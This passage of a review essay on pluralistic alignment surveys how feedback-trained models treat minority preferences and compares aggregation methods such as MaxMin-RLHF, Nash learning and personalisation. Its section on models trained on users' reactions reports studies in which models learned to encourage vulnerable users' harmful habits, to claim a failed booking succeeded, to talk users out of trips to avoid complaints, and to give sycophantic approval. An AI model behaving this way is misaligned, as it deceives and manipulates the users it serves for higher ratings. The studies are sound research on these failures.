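They liken ordinary training on human feedback to the second row, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have changed their minds. The third row looks safest for a dissenter, but it would also hold the majority to its original opinion, including people the dissenter might have persuaded. As with the changes of view under AI mediation, the ratings alone don't show whether someone changed their mind for a good reason.

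### Models trained on users' reactions

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot they were tempted by a harmful habit. Most gave good ratings to sensible advice, but a few gave them to encouragement. Even when these susceptible users made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from context and encouraged their habits, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't detect the change.

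The model gave a tiny group exactly what its members rated highly, even though this harmed them. That is close to the opposite of suppressing a minority's input. It was possible because the model could tell users apart, so it didn't need to choose between them.

Two other settings come nearer to changing what people want. In one, simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and were in a good mood afterwards if they did. The model learned to push them towards it, which improved its later ratings. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic. In the other setting, a booking tool failed, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered such lies out of the training data, the model instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather, which left them with no reason to complain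 about not getting a ticket.

A follow-up by Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, examines what happens when a model can't tell what users want. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model in conversations with simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then showed it 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. In half of the posts, other Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. The original model told 34% of those posters that they weren't in the wrong. That figure rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of simulated users who wanted validation.

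Asking for honesty did little to limit the rise in approval. Among people at fault, approval rose by about 11 percentage points for those who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by about 13 for those who made no request. The model still distinguished people who were at fault from those who weren't as well as before, but it approved of both more often. When Zhang, Xie and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, the model approved of nearly all the validation-seekers and became stricter with the others. So when goals were hidden, a minority of users changed the replies that everyone got, including people who had asked for honesty.

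Both experiments used simulated users, but some evidence comes from real ones. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's assistant to attract "Love" reactions, which users leave on about 0.1% of messages. The most strongly trained version got 28% more of them. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.7%, because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The reward model sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals, since users rarely leave a "Love" reaction on a refusal. Someone who thinks the assistant should refuse certain requests therefore has little influence through this signal, unless a separate safety score represents their view.

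*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed real conversations for signs that an assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users gave conversations with such signs more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when the assistant had actually distorted values or actions, but above average when it had distorted beliefs. Users' ratings therefore seem to discourage distortion of values and actions once it has happened, but they won't reliably discourage distortion of beliefs.

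### Which conditions current training meets

| Effect | Repeated retraining? | Long horizon? | Who has to give the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poorly served group shrinks (Hashimoto and colleagues) | Yes | No | Users who are free to leave |
| A learner exploits changes in its audience (Krueger and colleagues) | Repeated selection on later results | Usually | The audience it has affected |
| A system changes preferences to gain approval (Carroll and colleagues) | No | Usually | The same person before and after |
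| A model targets susceptible users (Williams and colleagues) | Several rounds in the experiments | No, one or two steps | Users it can tell apart |
| A model approves of everyone more (Zhang, Xie and colleagues) | No | No, one conversation | Users whose goals it can't see |

Ordinary training on paid raters' comparisons meets few of these conditions. Raters earn a wage, so they are unlikely to quit because a reply offends their values. As Williams and colleagues point out, the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply, so it can learn tricks that work on raters in general but can't target individuals. A persuasive reply can still win over the rater reading it.

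Training on live users meets more of these conditions. Meta went through 15 versions of its chat characters and trained the later ones partly on conversations with the public. Nie and colleagues sometimes adjusted the sample of conversations to match current traffic, which would leave out users who had already left. At other times they matched it to targets set in advance, which would not necessarily leave those users out. But the training optimized one reply at a time, and its main reward came from trained annotators. Nie and colleagues used predictions of whether users would continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up only to select training examples.

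Meta judges each version partly by a week-long test, the longest horizon in this process. Choosing versions this way resembles the selection in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, but people do the selecting, and eight public versions allow far less selection than a long automatic run. Han and colleagues suggest retention as a future training signal. A system rewarded for retention would lose reward by driving dissenters away, but it would have a stronger incentive to change what they want.

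None of the studies reviewed here observed a system acting to silence dissenting sources to become more consistent. Systems that learned to influence people did so to raise approval, and in the departure loop people left without the system seeking this. The toy recommender comes closest, since an audience of one type contains no disagreement, but it was rewarded for predicting clicks accurately.

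Designers have deliberately changed people's answers to suit a model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers taught people to judge behaviour the way the learning algorithm assumed they would. They also tried changing the question they asked, which had a significant effect only in some settings. The aim was to help the algorithm recover what people wanted, but people whose way of judging didn't fit its assumptions had to learn a different one.

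## Methods meant to keep minority values in, and what they cost

Teaching people to answer the way an algorithm expects changes the people to suit the system. Most work on pluralistic alignment tries to change the system instead. Sorensen and colleagues named three aims for this work in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which *Whose Alignment?* (2026) summarises:

- Overton pluralism: the system presents a range of reasonable responses. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable.
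- Steerable pluralism: the system faithfully adopts a particular perspective when someone asks it to.
- Distributional pluralism: the system's responses reflect how values are distributed in a population.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate the difference with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want to keep things as they are. Under the first aim, an assistant describes all three positions in one reply. Under the second, a user can ask it to put people with limited mobility first, and it argues from that priority. Under the third, it takes the three positions in 50%, 30% and 20% of its replies, respectively.

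### How researchers measure the three aims

For Overton pluralism, Wu and Bodhwani separate coverage (the share of people's actual views that a reply includes) from validity (the share of the views in the reply that people actually hold). If people hold four views and a reply lists five, three of which match, its coverage is 75% and its validity is 60%. Without validity, a model could score well by inventing positions.

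Current models leave out many viewpoints. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 60 questions with 1,208 people chosen to represent the US population. The models' average coverage scores were between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that adding a perspective to a reply never lowers its coverage score, even if the addition makes another group like the reply less. They asked 7,434 Americans to rate replies on 20 divisive issues. Some replies gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging reasonable disagreement. The two sides' approval of these replies differed by less than 5% on average, and it was less than 10% below people's approval of replies that took their own side. This is encouraging for people who disagree with a model's default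 answer, but the study used only two-sided issues on which the public is closely divided, so it doesn't show how a view held by 5% of people would fare.

To measure steerable pluralism, researchers check whether an instruction brings a model's answers closer to those of real people. Suppose 40% of a group supports a policy, and a model supports it 50% of the time by default. When told to answer as a member of the group, the model never supports it. Its answers have moved in the right direction, but they are now 40 percentage points from the group's instead of 10.

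For distributional pluralism, a common measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between two sets of shares:

distance = ½ × (sum over answers of |model's share − people's share|)

Suppose people choose three answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and a model gives them 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. The distance is only 0.1, even though the model never gives an answer that one person in ten would choose. An overall match can also hide larger errors. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two equally large groups, one with 80% support for a proposal and the other with 20%. A model that swaps the two figures still matches the true overall support of 50%.

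Auditing models this way is much more common than trying to fix them. According to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), few papers try to match a model's outputs to a population's values. Preference training may even move models away from this aim and towards Overton pluralism, in which a single reply covers the range of reasonable views. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that replies seemed less varied after training largely because the model left out unhelpful content and combined in one longer reply what the original model had said in several. A minority's view might therefore no longer appear as a separate answer but still be included in a longer one.

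### Training for the worst-off group

One way to protect a group is to make its satisfaction the objective. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a reward model for each group. It then looks for the policy that maximises

the smallest, over all groups g, of (average of r_g(y)),

with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Here r_g is group g's reward model.

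Suppose again that 75 people want direct replies, 25 want cautious ones, and each person's reward is the share of replies that suit them. The worst-off group's reward is highest when both groups get equal shares, so the assistant is cautious half the time. The 25 get half the replies despite being a quarter of the people, and a group of one in a hundred would also get half. The majority gets fewer replies that suit it than a proportional split would give, unless there is a compromise reply that both groups like.

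The method also has to decide which group is worst off, which comparisons alone can't show. A Bradley–Terry model determines only the differences between scores. If a developer adds 10 to every score in one group's reward model, the model predicts the same choices as before, but the group now looks well off and loses its protection.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that MaxMin-RLHF served a minority group worse as the group's share of the data shrank. The objective still favoured the minority, but the system estimated its preferences less accurately. The paper proposes a successor that learns traits the groups' preferences have in common, so that data from larger groups can improve the estimates for smaller ones. This should work well if the groups differ in a few respects, but if they differ in most, it could blur what is distinctive about the minority.

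Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, offer a more flexible guarantee, in which the developer sets a floor for each person's welfare and maximises total welfare without letting anyone fall below their floor. They measure welfare relative to a system that picks between two options at random, so someone with negative welfare would be better off with a coin toss. They prove that the best system under such floors still maximises a weighted sum, as in Harsanyi's theorem, but gives people who would otherwise fall below their floor as much extra weight as the guarantee requires.

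One test used the choices of 2,387 people who had compared language-model replies. Without floors on individual welfare, some people did worse than under a coin toss, even when the system maximised total welfare. Floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, and a small number of people accounted for most of the loss.

An extreme case shows why protecting a few people can reduce the majority's gains so much. Suppose 99 people want option A on every question, one person wants B, and all the questions matter equally. If nobody may do worse than under a coin toss, the system has to toss a coin every time, and the 99 do no better than chance. If the dissenter may lose up to 5% of the most they could have gained over a coin toss, the system can still choose A only 52.5% of the time. Real people don't disagree about everything equally, so the system can side with the dissenter on the questions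 that matter most to them and with the majority on the rest.

### Several reward models instead of one

A developer can also preserve disagreement by training several reward models. According to Halpern and colleagues, the usual approach sorts raters into clusters by demographics or voting patterns and trains one model for each. Someone has to decide what counts as a group. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), an earlier paper by four of them, avoids this step by looking for a small set of reward models that jointly match the observed votes. If 40% of people prefer a refusal to an answer, about 40% of the models should score the refusal higher. Choosing a model at random for each reply then keeps the 60–40 split.

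Matching the votes on every pair doesn't reveal who the people are, though. Consider two populations that rank the same three replies:

| | Half the people | The other half | Split on every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | A, B, C | C, B, A | 50–50 |
| Population 2 | B, A, C | C, A, B | 50–50 |

Two reward models built for the second population would give each user either B or C, even though they also match every vote from the first population. In that first population, half the people rank A first and nobody ranks B first, so the method would remove the reply that half of them like best. Here too, a second comparison from each person would help.

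The developer must also decide how to combine the models. Modular Pluralism, which Feng and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses a separate language model for each community and a final model that draws on their outputs. To match a population, it weights communities by size, for example by the numbers of Democrats and Republicans. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* objects that this assumes each community's model represents its community well, which is hard to test. Equal weights are no more neutral, because splitting one perspective into two components can then increase its influence without anyone changing their mind, as Wu and Bodhwani note.

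### How few viewpoints can stand in for many

A developer can't train a reward model for every person, so a few models have to represent everyone. Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, study what such a set can preserve. They treat each person and each reward model as a ranking of the possible replies. If four rankings represent 100 people, each stands for 25, and the set could meet any of three standards:

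| Standard | If at least 25 people … | … at least one of the four rankings must |
|---|---|---|
| Positional proportionality | place reply A among their top three | place A among its top three |
| Proportionality for solid coalitions | have the same three replies at the top, in any order | have those three at the top |
| Pairwise proportionality | prefer A to B | prefer A to B |

Fifty people would have a claim on two rankings, 75 on three, and so on. The same holds for any number of top places. Halpern, Liu and colleagues prove that a developer can always meet the positional standard or the one for solid coalitions, and can find suitable rankings efficiently. But pairwise proportionality can't always be met. Whenever a developer uses two or more rankings to represent a group with at least two more people than rankings, the group could hold opinions for which no choice of rankings works.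 A small set of equally weighted reward models therefore can't always preserve every head-to-head vote, even roughly.

The impossibility result no longer holds if opinions lie along a single spectrum and each person likes a reply less the further it is from their favourite. A similar condition removed the contradictions in collective judgment. Minorities whose views don't fit the main spectrum are therefore the hardest to represent in this way.

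Even the standards that developers can always meet round a group's share of the rankings down to a whole number. If four rankings are chosen for 100 people, a group of 24 is guaranteed none and a group of 49 is guaranteed only one. Meeting the standards may also require rankings that nobody holds. Halpern, Liu and colleagues give an example in which no set drawn from people's own rankings meets any of the three standards.

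When a system needs a single policy, proportionality has to take another form. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) shows how to apply several voting methods to this problem. One of them, the proportional veto core, lets a group block a share of the possible policies roughly equal to its share of the population, so a fifth of the population could rule out about a fifth of the policies. Like the opinion groups' veto over Anthropic's public constitution, this veto protects people from what they most dislike but doesn't give them what they want.

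### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback replaces the reward score with a game between two policies. Each policy produces a reply, and the policy whose reply more people prefer wins. Training aims for a policy that no other policy can beat on average. For a single prompt with a fixed list of replies, and without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the solution is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery.

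When majority preferences form a cycle, the maximal lottery gives each reply in the cycle some probability. Suppose 40 people rank three replies in the order A, B, C, 35 rank them B, C, A, and 25 rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. The lottery picks A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. Each reply's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so B, the first choice of 35 people, is picked less often than C, the first choice of 25.

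If one reply beats every other by majority, the lottery always picks it. With two options, even a 51–49 split gives the majority's reply every time. Without a drift penalty, Nash learning therefore produces preference collapse by design. It also removes the protection that the Borda effect gave the 40 people who wanted help with a warning, because it chooses plain help, which beats both the warning and a refusal by 60 to 40.

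The method still has advantages. Adding exact copies of a reply doesn't change the result. The method is also the one mentioned earlier that achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion without using a reward score. But that guarantee covers the population as a whole, so a policy can meet it while serving a particular group very badly.

### Choosing at random whose values apply

A system can also pick a person at random for each question and answer as that person would want. As with the Moral Machine data, each group then gets its exact share on average, and nobody has a reason to lie. The system doesn't have to identify any groups. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can match this method's average effects on people's welfare, exactly or as closely as the developer likes, so the developer doesn't have to train a model for each person.

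They also used four sets of real decisions to measure how much less welfare random choice produces than maximising total welfare. They estimated each person's preferences from that person's choices and assumed that welfare is a weighted sum of an option's features.

| Decisions | Welfare lost | Average majority margin (1 is unanimity) |
|---|---|---|
| Which patient gets a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
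| Which language-model reply is better | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Where donated food should go | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Whom a car with failed brakes should spare | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The losses were largest where votes were closest, because the losing side then decides more often. The food data came from only 19 people, so that figure is weak evidence about anyone else.

In theory, the loss has no upper limit. Suppose 90 people slightly prefer reply A, which gives each of them 1 unit of welfare, while ten badly need reply B, which gives each of them 100. Always choosing B produces 1,000 units. Random choice picks A 90% of the time, so the ten usually lose, and it produces 181 units on average. A majority vote would be even worse for them, because it would always pick A and produce only 90. Random choice gives a minority its share of the decisions, but not necessarily the decisions that matter most to it.

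Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a model trained in the ordinary way on everyone's pooled comparisons has the same effect on people's average welfare as one that answers each question by asking a random rater. The proof assumes that the model meets the same mix of questions in training and in use, and that the developer deploys the fitted probabilities unchanged. Under those conditions, pooling people's votes doesn't favour the majority beyond its share. Strongly tilting the probabilities toward the majority's answer breaks the equivalence, since it can turn a 60–40 split into 98–2.

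### Personalisation

An assistant that knows something about its users can give them different replies. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give the simplest case. Half the users get 1 unit from reply A and nothing from B, and the other half get the reverse. Any fixed mix of replies averages half a unit. If the assistant can tell the two groups apart, everyone can get a full unit.

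Their method handles overlapping groups, which matters because a user might be young, religious and a nurse at once. It learns from one comparison per user and aims for a policy such that no group would, on average, much prefer any fixed mix of replies. They tested it on comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group could have had 28% more welfare from the mix that suited it best. With the new method, the figure was 8%, and every group they examined did better.

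The guarantee requires more data for smaller groups. A developer needs roughly ten times as many users in total to serve a group that makes up 1% of users as accurately as one that makes up 10%. The guarantee also applies to a group's average, so someone who disagrees with most of their group can still get replies that suit the majority. Brodkey and colleagues prove that personalisation can't improve on the best worst-case guarantee for a shared policy if the assistant's information about users is unrelated to their preferences.

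Gârbacea argues that personalisation serves minority users better without making things worse for anyone else, and cites gains of 15–30% on the LaMP benchmark over models that don't personalise. This seems right for matters such as tone or technical detail. Gârbacea names filter bubbles, fixing people in their present values, and psychological manipulation as the main dangers, and proposes personalising only within safety limits that apply to everyone.

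There is some evidence that personalisation could create filter bubbles. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models covered fewer viewpoints once a user revealed a belief. If everyone gets replies that fit what they already think, dissenters get replies they like, but the majority stops hearing the dissenters' case. Personalisation can therefore give people more control over the replies they get while reducing their influence on the replies others get.

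### Actions that people have to share

Some decisions can't vary from one user to another. A hospital can give a donated kidney to only one patient, and a rule about dangerous information is useless if it binds only the people who approve of it. When people disagree about such a decision, some of them will get an outcome they oppose, whatever method the developer uses.

A model can still describe the disagreement when it explains its recommendation. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested models on clinical cases in which medical values conflict. Their explanations scored 0.86 out of 1 for mentioning the values on both sides, but only 0.61 for giving the two sides equal emphasis. Their recommendations were highly consistent, and a patient gets only one treatment even if the explanation mentions the values that lost.

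When a system makes many decisions, groups can take turns getting their way. An allocation rule could follow one group's priorities in some cases and another's in the rest, as random choice does. Turn-taking fails when a single decision one way settles the matter. Suppose 40% of people want an assistant to refuse a dangerous request, 60% want it to answer, and it refuses 40% of the time. Someone who asks five times has a 99% chance of getting at least one answer. The refusal rate matches the share of people who want refusal, but they have gained almost nothing. If one answer is enough to cause harm, preventing that harm requires refusing nearly every time, which overrides the majority.

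### What people consider a fair compromise

The methods so far differ on what a minority should get when people must share an outcome. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked Americans which of three health proposals was the best compromise between three equally large groups. In one case, a proposal saves each member of two groups $101 per medical visit and each member of the third $1, while another saves everyone $51. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201), so Nash bargaining, which maximizes the product, selects the second.

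Moore and colleagues used cases in which the product and the sum recommended different proposals. Without charts, 54% of answers matched the product and 17% matched the sum. Guessing would match each a third of the time. With charts, 67–76% matched the product and 11–18% matched the sum. People also preferred the product to a rule that maximises the smallest gain, which counts somewhat against training for the worst-off group.

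These results support giving up some total benefit so that nobody ends up with almost nothing. But every group was the same size, so the study doesn't show how much people think a small minority should get. Every proposal also helped everyone at least a little, whereas in a dispute about refusals, one side objects to what the other wants. Asking for the "best compromise" may also have nudged people towards an even split.

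The choice of rule doesn't always matter. In two collections of moral judgments, Moore and colleagues found that the sum and the product gave different answers at most about 1% of the time. In a third, called Value Kaleidoscope, they differed 15% of the time.

### Norms people could accept

Some philosophers and AI researchers think aggregating preferences is the wrong goal. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences don't capture everything people value, and that theories of rational choice don't establish which preferences are acceptable. They would align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and have everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards. We don't expect a good doctor or judge to maximise the public's average satisfaction, and people who disagree about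 a great deal can still agree on what a doctor should do.

Gabriel and Keeling argue in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025) that developers must be able to justify an AI system's behaviour to the people it affects, who hold different beliefs about what is valuable. They think the system should be aligned with a set of principles that comes out of a fair process.

Under this approach, the number of dissenters matters less than the grounds of their objection. John Rawls, whose work shaped the idea of public justification, called people reasonable if they are willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and to keep to them when others do. Demands that conflict with such terms are not grounds for a veto. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed comparing individuals' objections to a principle with their objections to the alternatives. On his test, an objection can fail, however many people share it,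 because every alternative would burden someone else more.

The norm-based view gives no weight to the manager's wish to avoid hiring women without getting sued, because the manager couldn't justify that policy to the women it would exclude. This would be true even if most raters agreed with the manager. The lone rater's objection in the video-game case might get more weight. It is weak if the rater merely finds the subject distasteful, since nobody has to read the reply. But if the rater has good evidence that the answer would help someone plan real violence, the objection shouldn't be dismissed just because the other three raters disagree.

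The view also explains why some filtering of opinions seems acceptable. A developer may be right to remove careless ratings and, for a different reason, calls to deny other people their rights. Neither reason justifies removing ratings just because few people agree with them.

Critics can fairly reply that the negotiation still has to combine conflicting judgments. If people disagree about which norms suit an assistant, someone must choose a voting rule, set the agenda or decide when the talks are over. The theorems about connected questions also apply to judgments about norms. A role also leaves many decisions open, since two people can agree that an assistant should be honest and careful but disagree about whether it should refuse a particular request. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that different systems can follow different standards. That would reduce the number of disputes, but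 it wouldn't help with systems whose actions affect everyone.

A more serious worry is who decides which objections are reasonable. Calling a view unreasonable excludes it before anyone counts it, and dominant groups have often called minorities' demands unreasonable. A fair process is supposed to prevent this, but somebody has to design the process and decide who takes part. In Anthropic's public consultation, moderators removed some statements as offensive, and the people who submitted them had no vote on the standard the moderators applied.
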